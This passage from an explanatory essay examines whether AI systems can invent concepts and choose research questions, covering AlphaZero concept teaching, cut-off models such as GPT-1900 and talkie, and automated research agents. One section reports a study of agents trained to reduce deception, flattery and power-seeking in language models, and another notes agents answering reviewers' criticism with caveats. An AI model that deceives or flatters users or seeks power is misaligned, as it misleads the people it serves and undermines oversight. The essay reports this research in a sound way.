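where *r* turns negative numbers into zero, as before. This is 1 if one switch is up and 0 otherwise. The second *r* is 1 only when both switches are up, so the network has a feature for "both", although the training examples mention only switches and lamps. Such a feature develops in training if it helps to reduce the network's error.

Designers can also influence which features develop. Raban Iten and colleagues (2020) trained a network called SciNet on the positions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth. It had to encode these positions as two internal numbers that would change by a constant amount at each time step, and use those numbers to predict later positions. Mars sometimes appears to move backwards, so its position in the sky doesn't change at a constant rate. The two numbers SciNet learned corresponded to the angles of Earth and Mars as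 seen from the Sun, which is the change of representation Copernicus made. However, the researchers imposed the requirement of constant change, and it rules out most alternatives.

The usual way to look for such a feature is a *linear probe*, which estimates a known quantity from a weighted sum of the network's internal values. Researchers report the fit as *R*², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. A high *R*² shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. Researchers can check this by strengthening the feature and seeing whether the output changes accordingly. They can also test whether the feature helps with a new task, which is closer to what people expect of someone who has a concept.

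### Teaching grandmasters

AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in AlphaZero's network that human players lacked. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player can pass to another, who can then use it to solve a task.

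They began with positions in which AlphaZero's search had preferred one line of play to others. For each, they looked for a direction *v* in the network's internal values such that

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step, where *z*⁺ is the network's internal state along the preferred line and *z*⁻ its state along a rejected one. They favoured directions that involve few of the network's values. To validate the method, they applied it to familiar strategic themes and found that strengthening the resulting directions made AlphaZero better at puzzles on those themes.

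Schut and colleagues filtered the directions they found by testing whether each concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't yet play the concept's moves, trained it on examples of the concept, and tested it on new ones. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then compared how well each remaining concept could be rebuilt from patterns in human games and from patterns in AlphaZero's games. They dropped 27.1% of these because they could be rebuilt too well from human games.

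Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The paper's percentages work out as follows.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

All four grandmasters improved, but four is a small sample, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. They also studied AlphaZero's lines, so they may have learned its general style of play rather than the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues controlled for this when they taught networks, and found that networks trained on random AlphaZero positions improved much less than those trained on examples of the concept. A second group of grandmasters studying random positions would have made the human result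 much stronger.

In one example, AlphaZero moves a bishop forward to provoke a pawn move, then pulls it back to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. The pawn move weakens Black's king, which lets White sacrifice the queen later. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas. Schut and colleagues think the new element may be how AlphaZero plans the sacrifice, which works only because of the weakness. If so, the concept is new to chess but combines old ideas, and AlphaZero doesn't describe it in words.

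### Orbits without gravity

A network can predict extremely well without forming the concept a physicist would look for. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. Djajadikerta's warning about patchworks of regularities was based on this network. Its predictions of the planets' positions in systems outside its training data had an *R*² above 0.9999.

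Vafa and colleagues gave the network a small amount of data on a new task to test whether it had already learned Newton's mechanics. How a learner generalizes from examples reveals what it assumes. A student who understands gravity could work out the force on a planet at any point in its orbit after seeing a few examples. The network saw the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system's orbits, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

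Vafa and colleagues then trained the network on forces from thousands of systems and used a program to find the formula that best described its predictions. Five samples produced five different formulas, none of which resembled Newton's law. Three didn't include the distance between the planet and its star. Such a program will return some formula for almost any set of numbers, so its output doesn't show that the network was really calculating these expressions. But when they gave a simpler learner the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

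Experiments with the board game Othello suggest that a network may learn only about as much as its task requires. Networks trained to predict legal moves often made errors in reconstructing the board that did not change which moves were legal. Predicting a planet's next position may not require the concept of force either, since Kepler could do it with ellipses.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *From Kepler to Newton*. They first noticed a problem with the data format for Vafa's network, which divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated them as separate words. This format didn't indicate that interval 3,500 was next to 3,501. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions the network received as input.

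With 100 past positions, the network encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With two positions it was the other way round, and the *R*² for force rose to about 0.999. The reason is in Newton's mechanics. For short, equal time steps Δ*t*,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δ*t*)².

The two positions supply everything here except the acceleration, which the network has to compute and which depends on the force. With 100 positions, the network can fit an ellipse and extend it, which also gave better long-range predictions.

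The same type of network can therefore develop either representation, depending on its input. But Liu and colleagues chose two positions as the input because they knew Newton's answer. They also knew to probe for force, and they acknowledge that probing requires knowing what to look for and that the network never produces an equation. All their planets orbited a sun of the same mass, so the network did not need a concept of mass. It learned how planets accelerate around one sun, which is much narrower than universal gravitation.

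### AI-Newton

The system in *AI-Newton* (Fang, Jian and colleagues, 2025) does write its concepts down. It worked from 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and slopes, including collisions, pendulums and orbits, and the measurements contained random errors. In up to 1,200 rounds of analysis, it defined an average of about 90 concepts and found about 50 general laws, including Newton's second law and the conservation of energy.

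In each round, the system takes one experiment and a few existing concepts, and looks for a combination that stays constant or equals zero. If a quantity stays constant in one experiment, the system names it and tries it in others. To define mass, for example, it hangs a ball from a standard spring and records how far the spring stretches. It then uses that number as the ball's mass in every other experiment. BACON.4 assigned a conductance to each wire in much the same way.

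AI-Newton arrived at the concept of energy by repairing a law. It found that total kinetic energy stays the same when balls collide and bounce apart perfectly. That total changes when a spring is involved, so AI-Newton searched for a simple extra term that would make it constant again. The term was the energy stored in the spring, and similar repairs added gravitational energy. Le Verrier also tried to save a law by adding something to it, and AI-Newton's method has the same risk. It works when the old law is a special case of the right one, as it was in all these experiments.

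In some runs, the system also defined mass by how quickly a ball bounces on a spring. This is inertial mass, the resistance to a push, while the hanging ball measures gravitational mass. AI-Newton found that the two were numerically equal. Einstein had treated this equality as a clue, but AI-Newton was designed to remove redundancy, so it kept only one.

Fang and colleagues say the system has no prior physical knowledge. It has no built-in laws, but they told it what a ball and a spring are, and which positions, lengths and times to measure. They supplied arithmetic, short forms for equations to try, and derivatives, which Newton had to help invent. They also gave it a template for properties that belong to an object and can be measured in a chosen experiment, and mass fits that template exactly.

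### The question mark

*Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) divides discoveries in physics into three rough categories. Category A contains new solutions and capabilities, such as a prediction or a device. B contains new laws and equations, such as Kepler's. C contains new mathematical frameworks and principles, such as calculus or general relativity. The paper lists achievements by AI in A, including weather prediction, and in B, including a formula for the concentration of dark matter, but has only a question mark for AI in C.

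Several of the programs above have done something like Category C on a small scale. AM got from lists to numbers, and DreamCoder got from arithmetic to vectors. Shalyt and colleagues name vector calculus as a human achievement in that category. But people already had numbers and vectors, and had designed starting languages from which a program could reach them. AlphaZero's concepts have the strongest claim to being historically new, though they are ideas within chess. These results don't fill in the question mark, but they are evidence against the stronger view that machines have no means of making such a step.

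The question mark also doesn't mean that AI has never invented a concept. Shalyt and colleagues put the Ginzburg–Landau theory of superconductivity in Category B, even though it introduced a new quantity, the order parameter, that physicists now use in many other fields. A discovery can therefore depend on a new concept without creating a new framework, so the first two categories may also contain concepts invented by machines.

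Shalyt and colleagues think the harder task for AI is to estimate which of many new ideas are worth developing. They don't think the obstacle is a lack of creativity, and they cite recent mathematical results by AI as evidence. Top physicists can judge which ideas are promising but rarely write down how they do it, so a model has little to learn from. That explanation can't be complete, because AlphaZero learned to judge chess positions extremely well without any human examples. It could play millions of games, and each one ended in a win, a loss or a draw. A physicist who proposes a new framework may wait decades for the result.

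## Can models find questions worth asking?

A scientist has to choose a question before she can test an idea. In *The Einstein AI model* (March 2025), Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argued that current models fail at choosing questions. He had been a straight-A student who could predict his professors' exam questions, but as a doctoral student he was shocked to find that he was a mediocre researcher. He couldn't invent anything that wasn't already in a book, and he found it hard to doubt what he had learned.

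He thinks language models are in the same position. Developers measure them with exams of very hard questions with known answers, such as FrontierMath. In his view, breakthroughs come from questions that nobody has thought of or dared to ask, such as whether the Earth goes round the Sun. He has also made the stronger claim that asking the question is the hard part of science, and that the answer is often obvious afterwards (Nolan, 2025, *AI is more likely to create a generation of ‘yes-men on servers’*). He also blamed training that favours the most likely answer.

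Some people had offered AlphaGo's move 37 as a counterexample. Wolf replied that the move, however surprising, was a very good exam answer, because the rules of Go had already set the question of how to win from that position. For him, inventing a game as good as Go would be the equivalent of Einstein's work.

In the late 2000s, Cameron Browne's program Ludi invented board games by recombining the rules of existing ones. It played each new game against itself and rated it on qualities such as how long the outcome stayed uncertain. One of its games, Yavalath, in which four in a row wins but three in a row loses, went on sale. Yavalath is a lesser game than Go, and Browne had chosen the qualities by comparing them with people's opinions of existing games. But Ludi makes Wolf's example less clear-cut. A machine can easily propose new games, but it is hard to know which ones people will want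 to play.

A more direct reply to Wolf is that much of the best science answers questions somebody else asked. Andrew Wiles proved a theorem that Pierre de Fermat had stated more than 350 years earlier. The AI program AlphaFold, which won its developers a share of a Nobel Prize, predicts the shapes of proteins, which biologists had been trying to do for about 50 years. Even relativity fits Wolf's account only partly. Physicists were already asking why they couldn't detect the Earth's motion through the ether, and by 1912 Max Abraham and Gunnar Nordström were also looking for a theory of gravity compatible with special relativity. Einstein didn't have to discover that there was a problem, though his answers required him to drop assumptions that his rivals kept.

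Wolf's CRISPR example supports him better. Biologists knew CRISPR as part of a bacterial immune system for years before Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using it to edit genes. Biologists could have kept studying bacterial immunity without asking whether the system could edit genes.

### Three tests for a question

A good research question can be answered, hasn't been answered yet, and has an answer that would matter. A model can check some of these criteria much more fully than others.

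A model can search the literature for an existing answer faster than any person, but it can miss one that uses different terminology and can't find one that hasn't been published. Checking in advance whether a question can be answered is harder. In machine learning, a model can often run a small experiment and estimate how large a decisive one would have to be. In mathematics, attempts may fail for decades without showing that the question is unanswerable.

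Decision theory has a precise way to measure whether an answer matters. Suppose the bridge takes the driver 10 minutes when it is clear and 40 when it is jammed, which happens on half of all days, while the ring road always takes 20. Without further information, she should take the ring road, since the bridge averages 25 minutes. If she could find out about the bridge each morning, she would take it on clear days and average

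½ × 10 + ½ × 20 = 15 minutes.

The answer is therefore worth five minutes a day. If the ring road took 45 minutes, she would use the bridge whatever the answer was, so asking would save her no time.

A model can do this calculation if it has a list of the options and their probabilities. Nobody has that list for a new scientific question, but a model can still take each possible answer in turn and predict what else would change if it were true. This would eliminate many pointless questions. But both models and people would undervalue a question whose main use nobody has imagined yet.

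### Would a model have asked about compressed sensing?

A scanner can recover some images from fewer measurements than they have pixels, even though each pixel's brightness is a separate unknown. Suppose an image is a row of 1,000 pixels, and all but one are dark. The scanner first measures the total brightness and gets 6. It then multiplies each pixel's brightness by its position in the row, adds up the results and gets 2,400. Since 2,400 ÷ 6 = 400, the bright pixel must be number 400, and the scanner has recovered the whole image from two measurements.

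Real images can be represented by numbers that are mostly close to zero, which is why image files compress so well. In the mid-2000s, Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg, Terence Tao and David Donoho showed that a scanner can exploit this without knowing in advance which numbers matter. If only *k* of *N* numbers are non-zero, a suitable random set of roughly *k* log(*N*/*k*) measurements is enough to recover the image. Donoho asked why anyone should collect all the data when software would discard most of it afterwards. His question passes all three tests, and because every large hospital had MRI scanners, the consequences were easy to see once someone had asked it.

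In a commentary that Nautilus also published, a mathematician doubts that current models would have come up with such questions. This is an informed opinion about a hypothetical case. Asking a current model can't test it, because the model's training data includes the answer. A fair test would use a model trained only on text from before 2004 and ask it for a short list, say the 20 most promising questions in imaging, because a list of 10,000 would probably include the right one by accident. If the model missed the question, the experimenters could supply it and see whether the model found the mathematics. Success would show that asking the question had been the missing step.

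Today's strongest models could take a slower version of the test. Models and researchers would each submit sealed lists of questions, and judges would open them ten years later to see which questions had turned out to matter.

### Good ideas on paper

In 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford had experts judge research ideas straight away. The ideas came from either human experts or an agent, a language model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the agent looked up papers, produced 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Reviewers who didn't know which ideas came from the agent rated its ideas as more novel than the human experts'.

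In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had people carry out the ideas. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers one idea about language models, 24 from the agent and 19 from humans. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short papers. They could adjust experimental details but not the core method. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. The table shows average scores out of 10.

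| | Human idea, before | AI idea, before | Human idea, after | AI idea, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 5.78 | 4.90 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 5.65 | 4.48 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 6.00 | 4.78 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 5.38 | 3.97 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost their whole lead. With only 43 projects, the human ideas' final lead could be due to chance, but the larger fall in the AI ideas' scores is statistically significant on all four measures. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so the scores are now out of date, but the finding about the judges may hold for longer. Scores before and after the experiments were mostly only weakly correlated, so even experts could not tell very well from a proposal which ideas would work. Any study that relies only on ratings of proposals has this weakness, even if it tests a much better model.

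### Half of the ideas build bridges

A model can also produce ideas that look fine individually but are too alike. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) took 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences and identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired each one. They gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and asked for a new idea. One of the nine, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, then sorted the human and machine ideas by the kind of research gap they addressed.

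Only 12.1% of the human papers were mainly about connecting separate lines of work, compared with 47.1% to 64.2% of the models' ideas. People more often started from a missing explanation, a hidden failure or a lack of evidence. Even for the model closest to the human distribution, over a third of the ideas would have to be in different categories to match it.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly higher than the human papers for identifying a specific obstacle and lower for boilerplate, so its ideas weren't simply vague. The set-up may also exaggerate the difference, because only the models were told to find gaps across six papers, an instruction that would incline anyone to connect them. And the study compares each model with thousands of people, any one of whom might have a favourite kind of idea too. That is the right comparison if a whole field relies on the same few models, but it shows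 less about whether a model is narrower than a single scientist.

### The same model with and without a score

Two studies from the summer of 2026 gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 research problems that people had chosen. It failed badly in one and did better than experienced researchers in the other.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tables receives data unlike what it was built for. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and access to the web, and had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both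 clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering, ran hundreds of experiments and suggested hypotheses close to the authors' own first ideas. They made mistakes on the smaller questions within the larger one, such as which data would settle a hypothesis and whether a failed test was big enough to count. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model and, when none worked, concluded that no such signal would. One of the original authors called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the problems, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

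Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders had their own preferred approach and knew they were reading AI-written work. However, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran into nearly all the same problems when given one of the tasks.

The other study is about alignment failures, meaning behaviour that a model's developers don't want, such as deceiving users or flattering them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set teams of five agents to work on ten of these. An agent proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, received a score, and tried again for up to two days. On each benchmark, the score was

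(trained model − untrained model) ÷ (perfect score − untrained model),

and the agents had to raise the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 64% of the gap on one benchmark and nothing on another would score zero, so they couldn't succeed by fixing only one symptom.

Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%. This comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. In a fairer comparison, 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, so the agents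 apparently didn't need a person to tell them where to start on these problems.

The agents did need the score, which showed them within an hour or so whether an approach was promising. Kirgis's agents had to judge that for themselves. People had also noticed that models flatter and deceive, decided that this mattered, and built the benchmarks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that the agents would have no score to improve if nobody had measured the failure. They suggest training a model to forecast new kinds of failure, which would automate some of the work of finding questions as well.

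The agents' methods were also repetitive. Almost all (98%) of the methods against flattery used the same basic technique. When the experimenters accepted only methods that another model rated as novel, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 out of 100. The human ideas scored 36. In a separate audit of behaviour, the novel method did worse on flattery, although a similarly novel one did much better on power-seeking. Getting a model to propose something unusual is therefore easy, but researchers still need results to judge whether it was worth trying.

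### Who sets the agenda?

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. Humans intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

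OpenAI also reports that high-level planning makes up a very small fraction of the text its agents produce. This is weak evidence about what the agents can do, because a research question may take one sentence while the code to answer it takes thousands of lines. The fraction also depends on what researchers choose to delegate. A better measure would be how often agents that are free to choose a project pick one that their human colleagues later decide to continue.

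Developers have an obvious reason to start with questions people have already set. According to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, most recent discoveries made with AI have been in areas where checking is relatively fast. In mathematics, for instance, agents are working through the open problems Paul Erdős left, and people also posed the best-known problems behind the proofs of 2026.

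Anthropic's own biology laboratory tried a looser assignment that September. It gave Claude agents a large database of genetic sequences and five examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that the agents were told to look for "interesting new examples". About 950 agents searched for 21 hours and selected 20 candidates. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria, and filed a report. The pattern resembles the repeats in CRISPR, but nobody yet knows what the system does. Anthropic named the enzymes ARTs. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports the company's statement that its scientists only gave the initial instructions and did the laboratory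 work.

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he had been studying the same enzymes for four years. He had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and an unpublished manuscript about them to Claude. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists can't access them. Mestre told CNN that he can't show that his work reached the model. He now thinks it more plausible that the search involved much more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic's report didn't include the exact prompts. The report's lead author used to work in Doudna's laboratory.

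If Mestre's drafts did reach the model, the episode shows very little about whether models can find questions worth asking. If they didn't, and the prompts were as open as Anthropic says, Claude picked out from more than 200,000 genes a puzzle that Mestre, a specialist, had independently judged worth four years of work. That would be evidence that it can find good questions. In Boden's terms, the idea would be new to the system, though not new in history. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that a system using its own judgement about what is interesting is a real shift from one analysing a dataset on request. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin considered the work a needle-in-a-haystack search orchestrated by experts, rather than an imaginative breakthrough.

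Anthropic could settle some of this by publishing the prompts and the agents' logs, and by repeating the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre uploaded anything. It could also ask outside biologists to assess the other 19 candidates. Finding one good puzzle among 20 oddities is useful, but a model that reliably recognizes which questions matter should find several.

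## Could a model that knew only the science of 1900 discover relativity?

It is hard to establish whether Claude had read Mestre's drafts, but every current model has certainly read many explanations of relativity. To find out whether a model could have discovered the theory, developers would need a *cut-off model*, which learns only from text written before a chosen date.

At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and testing whether it finds general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (*DeepMind CEO*, The Asia Business Daily). In an earlier interview, quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, he asked more loosely whether a system could come up with relativity using the information Einstein had.

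The choice of date makes a big difference to how much of the discovery is left.

| Cut-off | What the model could have read | What it would still have to find |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | The failed search for the ether, Mercury's excess, the geometry of curved spaces | Special and general relativity |
| End of 1904 | Also Lorentz's equations for moving bodies | The same, with much of the mathematics of special relativity in place |
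| 1911 | Also special relativity and the equivalence principle | Gravity as curved space and time, and the field equations |
| End of 1913 | Also the *Entwurf* theory | The correct field equations |

Hassabis's 1911 model could read in Einstein's papers that time is not the same for everyone. It would still have to develop a new theory of gravity, but it wouldn't have to give up universal time without help, which was one of the hardest steps. A model that knew only the science of 1900 would have to do both.

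### A protocol for the test

*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, May 2026) proposed a more detailed procedure. The developers first submit their system's design and training method. A committee of experts then chooses a historical breakthrough and collects everything people knew before it, and the system may learn from nothing else. The testers describe the problems scientists of the time couldn't solve. A team of experts then acts as the system's research assistants. If the system asks for an experiment that was possible in the period, they supply the result. If the experiment wasn't possible, the system can propose another, and the team has to get it done.

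The run ends when the system either gives an answer it claims is correct or gives up. The system passes if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

The research assistants are a good idea, because choosing what to measure is part of a discovery. The stopping rule is too strict, though, because Einstein would have failed under it with his 1913 *Entwurf* equations, which he replaced with the correct ones in 1915.

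Benrimoh and colleagues warn testers not to guide the system by accident, but one of their examples does so. For special relativity, they suggest asking the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. No experiment had shown this effect by 1905. It follows from Einstein's theory, so asking about it reveals part of the answer.

The graders must also decide what counts as "formally equivalent". Lorentz kept the ether and universal time, yet his equations for moving bodies have the same mathematical form as Einstein's. A system that reproduced Lorentz's theory might pass because its equations match Einstein's, even though it kept universal time.

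### GPT-1900

Michael Hla has tried a small version of the test. He trained GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion parameters, on old books and newspapers. The text came to about 22 billion tokens (words or word fragments), which is very little for a language model.

Hla publishes the models under the username mhla, with a short description of how he made each one. After the general training, he trained the model further on physics texts. He then used 32,489 pairs of questions and answers to train it to hold a conversation, leaving out pairs with strong opinions or political positions. Finally, he used reinforcement learning on what he calls contradictions. The model receives evidence about the photoelectric effect (light knocking electrons out of metal), the glow of hot objects, or radioactive decay, and has to reason about why nineteenth-century physics can't explain it.

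mhla's *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* gives a physics score of 0.58 for one version, without explaining the scale, and recommends a later version, v11, as the best. Hla himself judged the model too small for meaningful reasoning.

Independent tests support him. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested several cut-off models on the harder part of ARC, a multiple-choice school science test unrelated to Chollet's puzzles of the same name. Before its conversation training, GPT-1900 scored 23.9%, about the same as guessing among four options. The modern wording may have lowered its score, since its score on a different test rose from 32.3% to 36.0% when the questions were in the style of the 1800s. But a model this weak at school science would probably fail to discover relativity whether or not language models can invent concepts.

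Its training text isn't strictly from before 1900 either. According to mhla's *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard 22-billion-token base model "includes some post-1900 data". The contradiction models appear to descend from that base, and mhla's *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)* shows that their physics texts run up to 1905. Those five years matter because Max Planck explained the glow of hot objects in December 1900 by assuming that energy comes in fixed amounts, and Lorentz published his equations in 1904. If a contradiction model proposes that energy comes in lumps, the idea may have come from Planck's work in its training text. mhla's *GPT-1905*, a sister model with about 40 billion tokens, openly includes the early work of both men.

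Hla also built a cleaner line of models, using only pre-1900 texts for both the base model and the physics training. His filter rejects any document that contains a word such as "photon" or "spacetime", or five or more explicit dates after 1900. But even this line goes through conversation training, and Luo and colleagues note that a modern language model wrote GPT-1900's example answers. mhla's *GPT-1900 D34 Discovery RL v1*, which describes another version, lists the training stages but not the base model. An impressive answer from GPT-1900 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version produced it.

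The scores may also be inflated. Hla saved the v6 model at step 385 because it did best on the evaluation there, and mhla's *GPT-1900 Drafts* includes a version 12 of the same training. When someone picks the best of many attempts on one test, part of the winning score is luck. Testing the chosen model on a second set of problems, unused until the end, would show how much of its score was luck.

### Prompts and graders that know the answer

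A physicist in 1900 had thousands of experimental results and didn't know which ones would overthrow her theories. Hla selects the decisive results for the prompts and tells the model that existing physics can't explain them. This is a reasonable way to train a small model, but it removes much of the work of discovery. Naming the Michelson–Morley experiment would give a similar advantage because, as Djajadikerta notes, even Michelson didn't think at the time that it ruled out the ether.

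*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) warns that in rediscovery experiments, the people who build the system know what they are looking for and can bias the result without meaning to, for example by choosing a convenient representation.

The reward can also carry knowledge from after 1900. If a grader who knows modern physics scores hundreds of attempts at the same problem, the model can learn the answer from the scores, even if it has read only nineteenth-century texts. Twenty yes-or-no replies are enough to single out one idea among a million, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The final test must therefore use problems on which the model has never been scored.

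Graders with hindsight can easily read too much into an answer. Newton thought light consisted of particles, and old books discuss his view at length. A pre-1900 model could repeat it and seem to anticipate Einstein's work on the photoelectric effect. Similarly, the English mathematician William Clifford suggested in the 1870s that matter might be nothing more than variation in the curvature of space. A model that repeated his suggestion could seem to be describing general relativity. Neither Newton nor Clifford had the theory that later made his idea useful.

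A number is harder to misread. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) distinguishes explaining a known result, as Einstein did with Mercury, from predicting a new one, which counts for more. His new prediction was that light passing close to the Sun bends by an angle of

4*GM* ÷ (*c*²*R*),

where *R* is the Sun's radius and the other letters mean the same as before. This comes to about 1.75 arcseconds, twice the Newtonian estimate, and astronomers checked it during the eclipse of 1919. In 1911 Einstein himself had still predicted only about half the correct angle. Graders could therefore ask a 1911 model for the angle and compare its answer with the measurement. A model that had only learned to talk about curved space would have no way to get the factor of two, except by guessing.

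Graders who know the accepted answer can also mark a correct one as wrong. *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT, describes a test of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. The physicists who wrote the problems first counted several of GPT-6 Astra's answers as errors, then found the mistakes in their own solutions. An equally strong model that knew only the science of 1900 might reach relativity by a valid route unlike Einstein's, and graders might mark it wrong.

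### talkie and other large cut-off models

Much larger models than GPT-1900 now exist. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Levine and colleagues chose that date because American copyright on those works has expired. Talkie can't be used to test whether a model could discover relativity, because its training text already explains the theory. They suggest testing it on later inventions, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines and a 1935 helicopter patent, but report no attempt at these.

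They did measure how surprising talkie finds nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. The measure is

−log₂ *p*(description) ÷ length in bytes,

where a byte is usually one letter, and a higher value means that the model thought the text less likely. Surprise increases after 1930, particularly for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. So the cut-off mostly works, though an average can't rule out individual leaks.

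In another experiment, the model saw a few short programs in Python, a computer language invented decades after its cut-off, and had to write new ones. It did far worse than a "modern twin" with the same design but trained on web text. All of its correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples. In the best case, it saw a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This suggests that it understood what it means to reverse an operation, but it copied the rest of the program from the example.

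Ranke-4B, which Luo and colleagues credit to a team of economic historians, is a family of models trained on 80 billion tokens, with cut-offs between 1913 and 1946. Luo and colleagues trained their own 7.24-billion-parameter model, TypewriterLM, on text from 1700 to 1913. They mention Hassabis's test as a possible use for such models but didn't try it.

Levine and colleagues planned to release a successor to talkie in the summer of 2026 that would be about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. But in September, *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, still used the 13-billion-parameter version of talkie. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) applied the method to classical Chinese in October.

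### How later text gets in

Luo and colleagues asked several models about 1,744 historical events. On the stricter of two standards, talkie explained 34.5% of the events before its cut-off and none of those after it. TypewriterLM explained 6.2% of the earlier events and 0.1% of the later ones, or one event. On the looser standard, which doesn't require the right year, talkie explained 0.9% of the later events, or around nine.

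These rates are low, but a single leak could spoil a test on relativity. The rates may also understate the problem, because TypewriterLM can't recall most of the history it was supposed to learn. It could have read about many later events without showing it.

TypewriterLM had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced these two leaks to long-running series that began before 1913. The library catalogue sometimes dates a whole series by its first volume, so the filter let later volumes through. Scientific journals are also long-running series, so the same error could let in papers on relativity. *Annalen der Physik*, where Einstein published his main papers on the subject, began in 1799.

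Modern knowledge also enters through later introductions and footnotes in old books, and through the software that turns scanned pages into text. Older software makes so many errors that, with the same amount of computing, a model learns only 30% as well as it would from text typed by people. Simple cleaning raises this to about 70%. Newer AI-based software reads the pages better, but Levine and colleagues found that it sometimes inserts modern facts.

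The last stages of training can undo the filtering. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade talkie's replies and conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 to polish them, and they acknowledge that this makes the model less true to its period. Luo and colleagues were stricter, limiting each example answer to words from the relevant old passage, apart from small grammatical words such as "the". Their model, TypewriterLM, still followed instructions about as well as GPT-1900, so developers can keep most modern language out of this stage without making the model much worse at following instructions.

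### The models that can reason have read the answer

GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 49 of 50 problems that the test-makers estimate would each take an expert almost a day, which shows that a current model can do very advanced physics with known methods. But Astra's training data includes relativity, and the models trained without it are far weaker. In *Chronologic*, the conversational version of talkie scored 22.6% on questions of knowledge, compared with 94.4% for Kimi K3, a leading open model of 2026.

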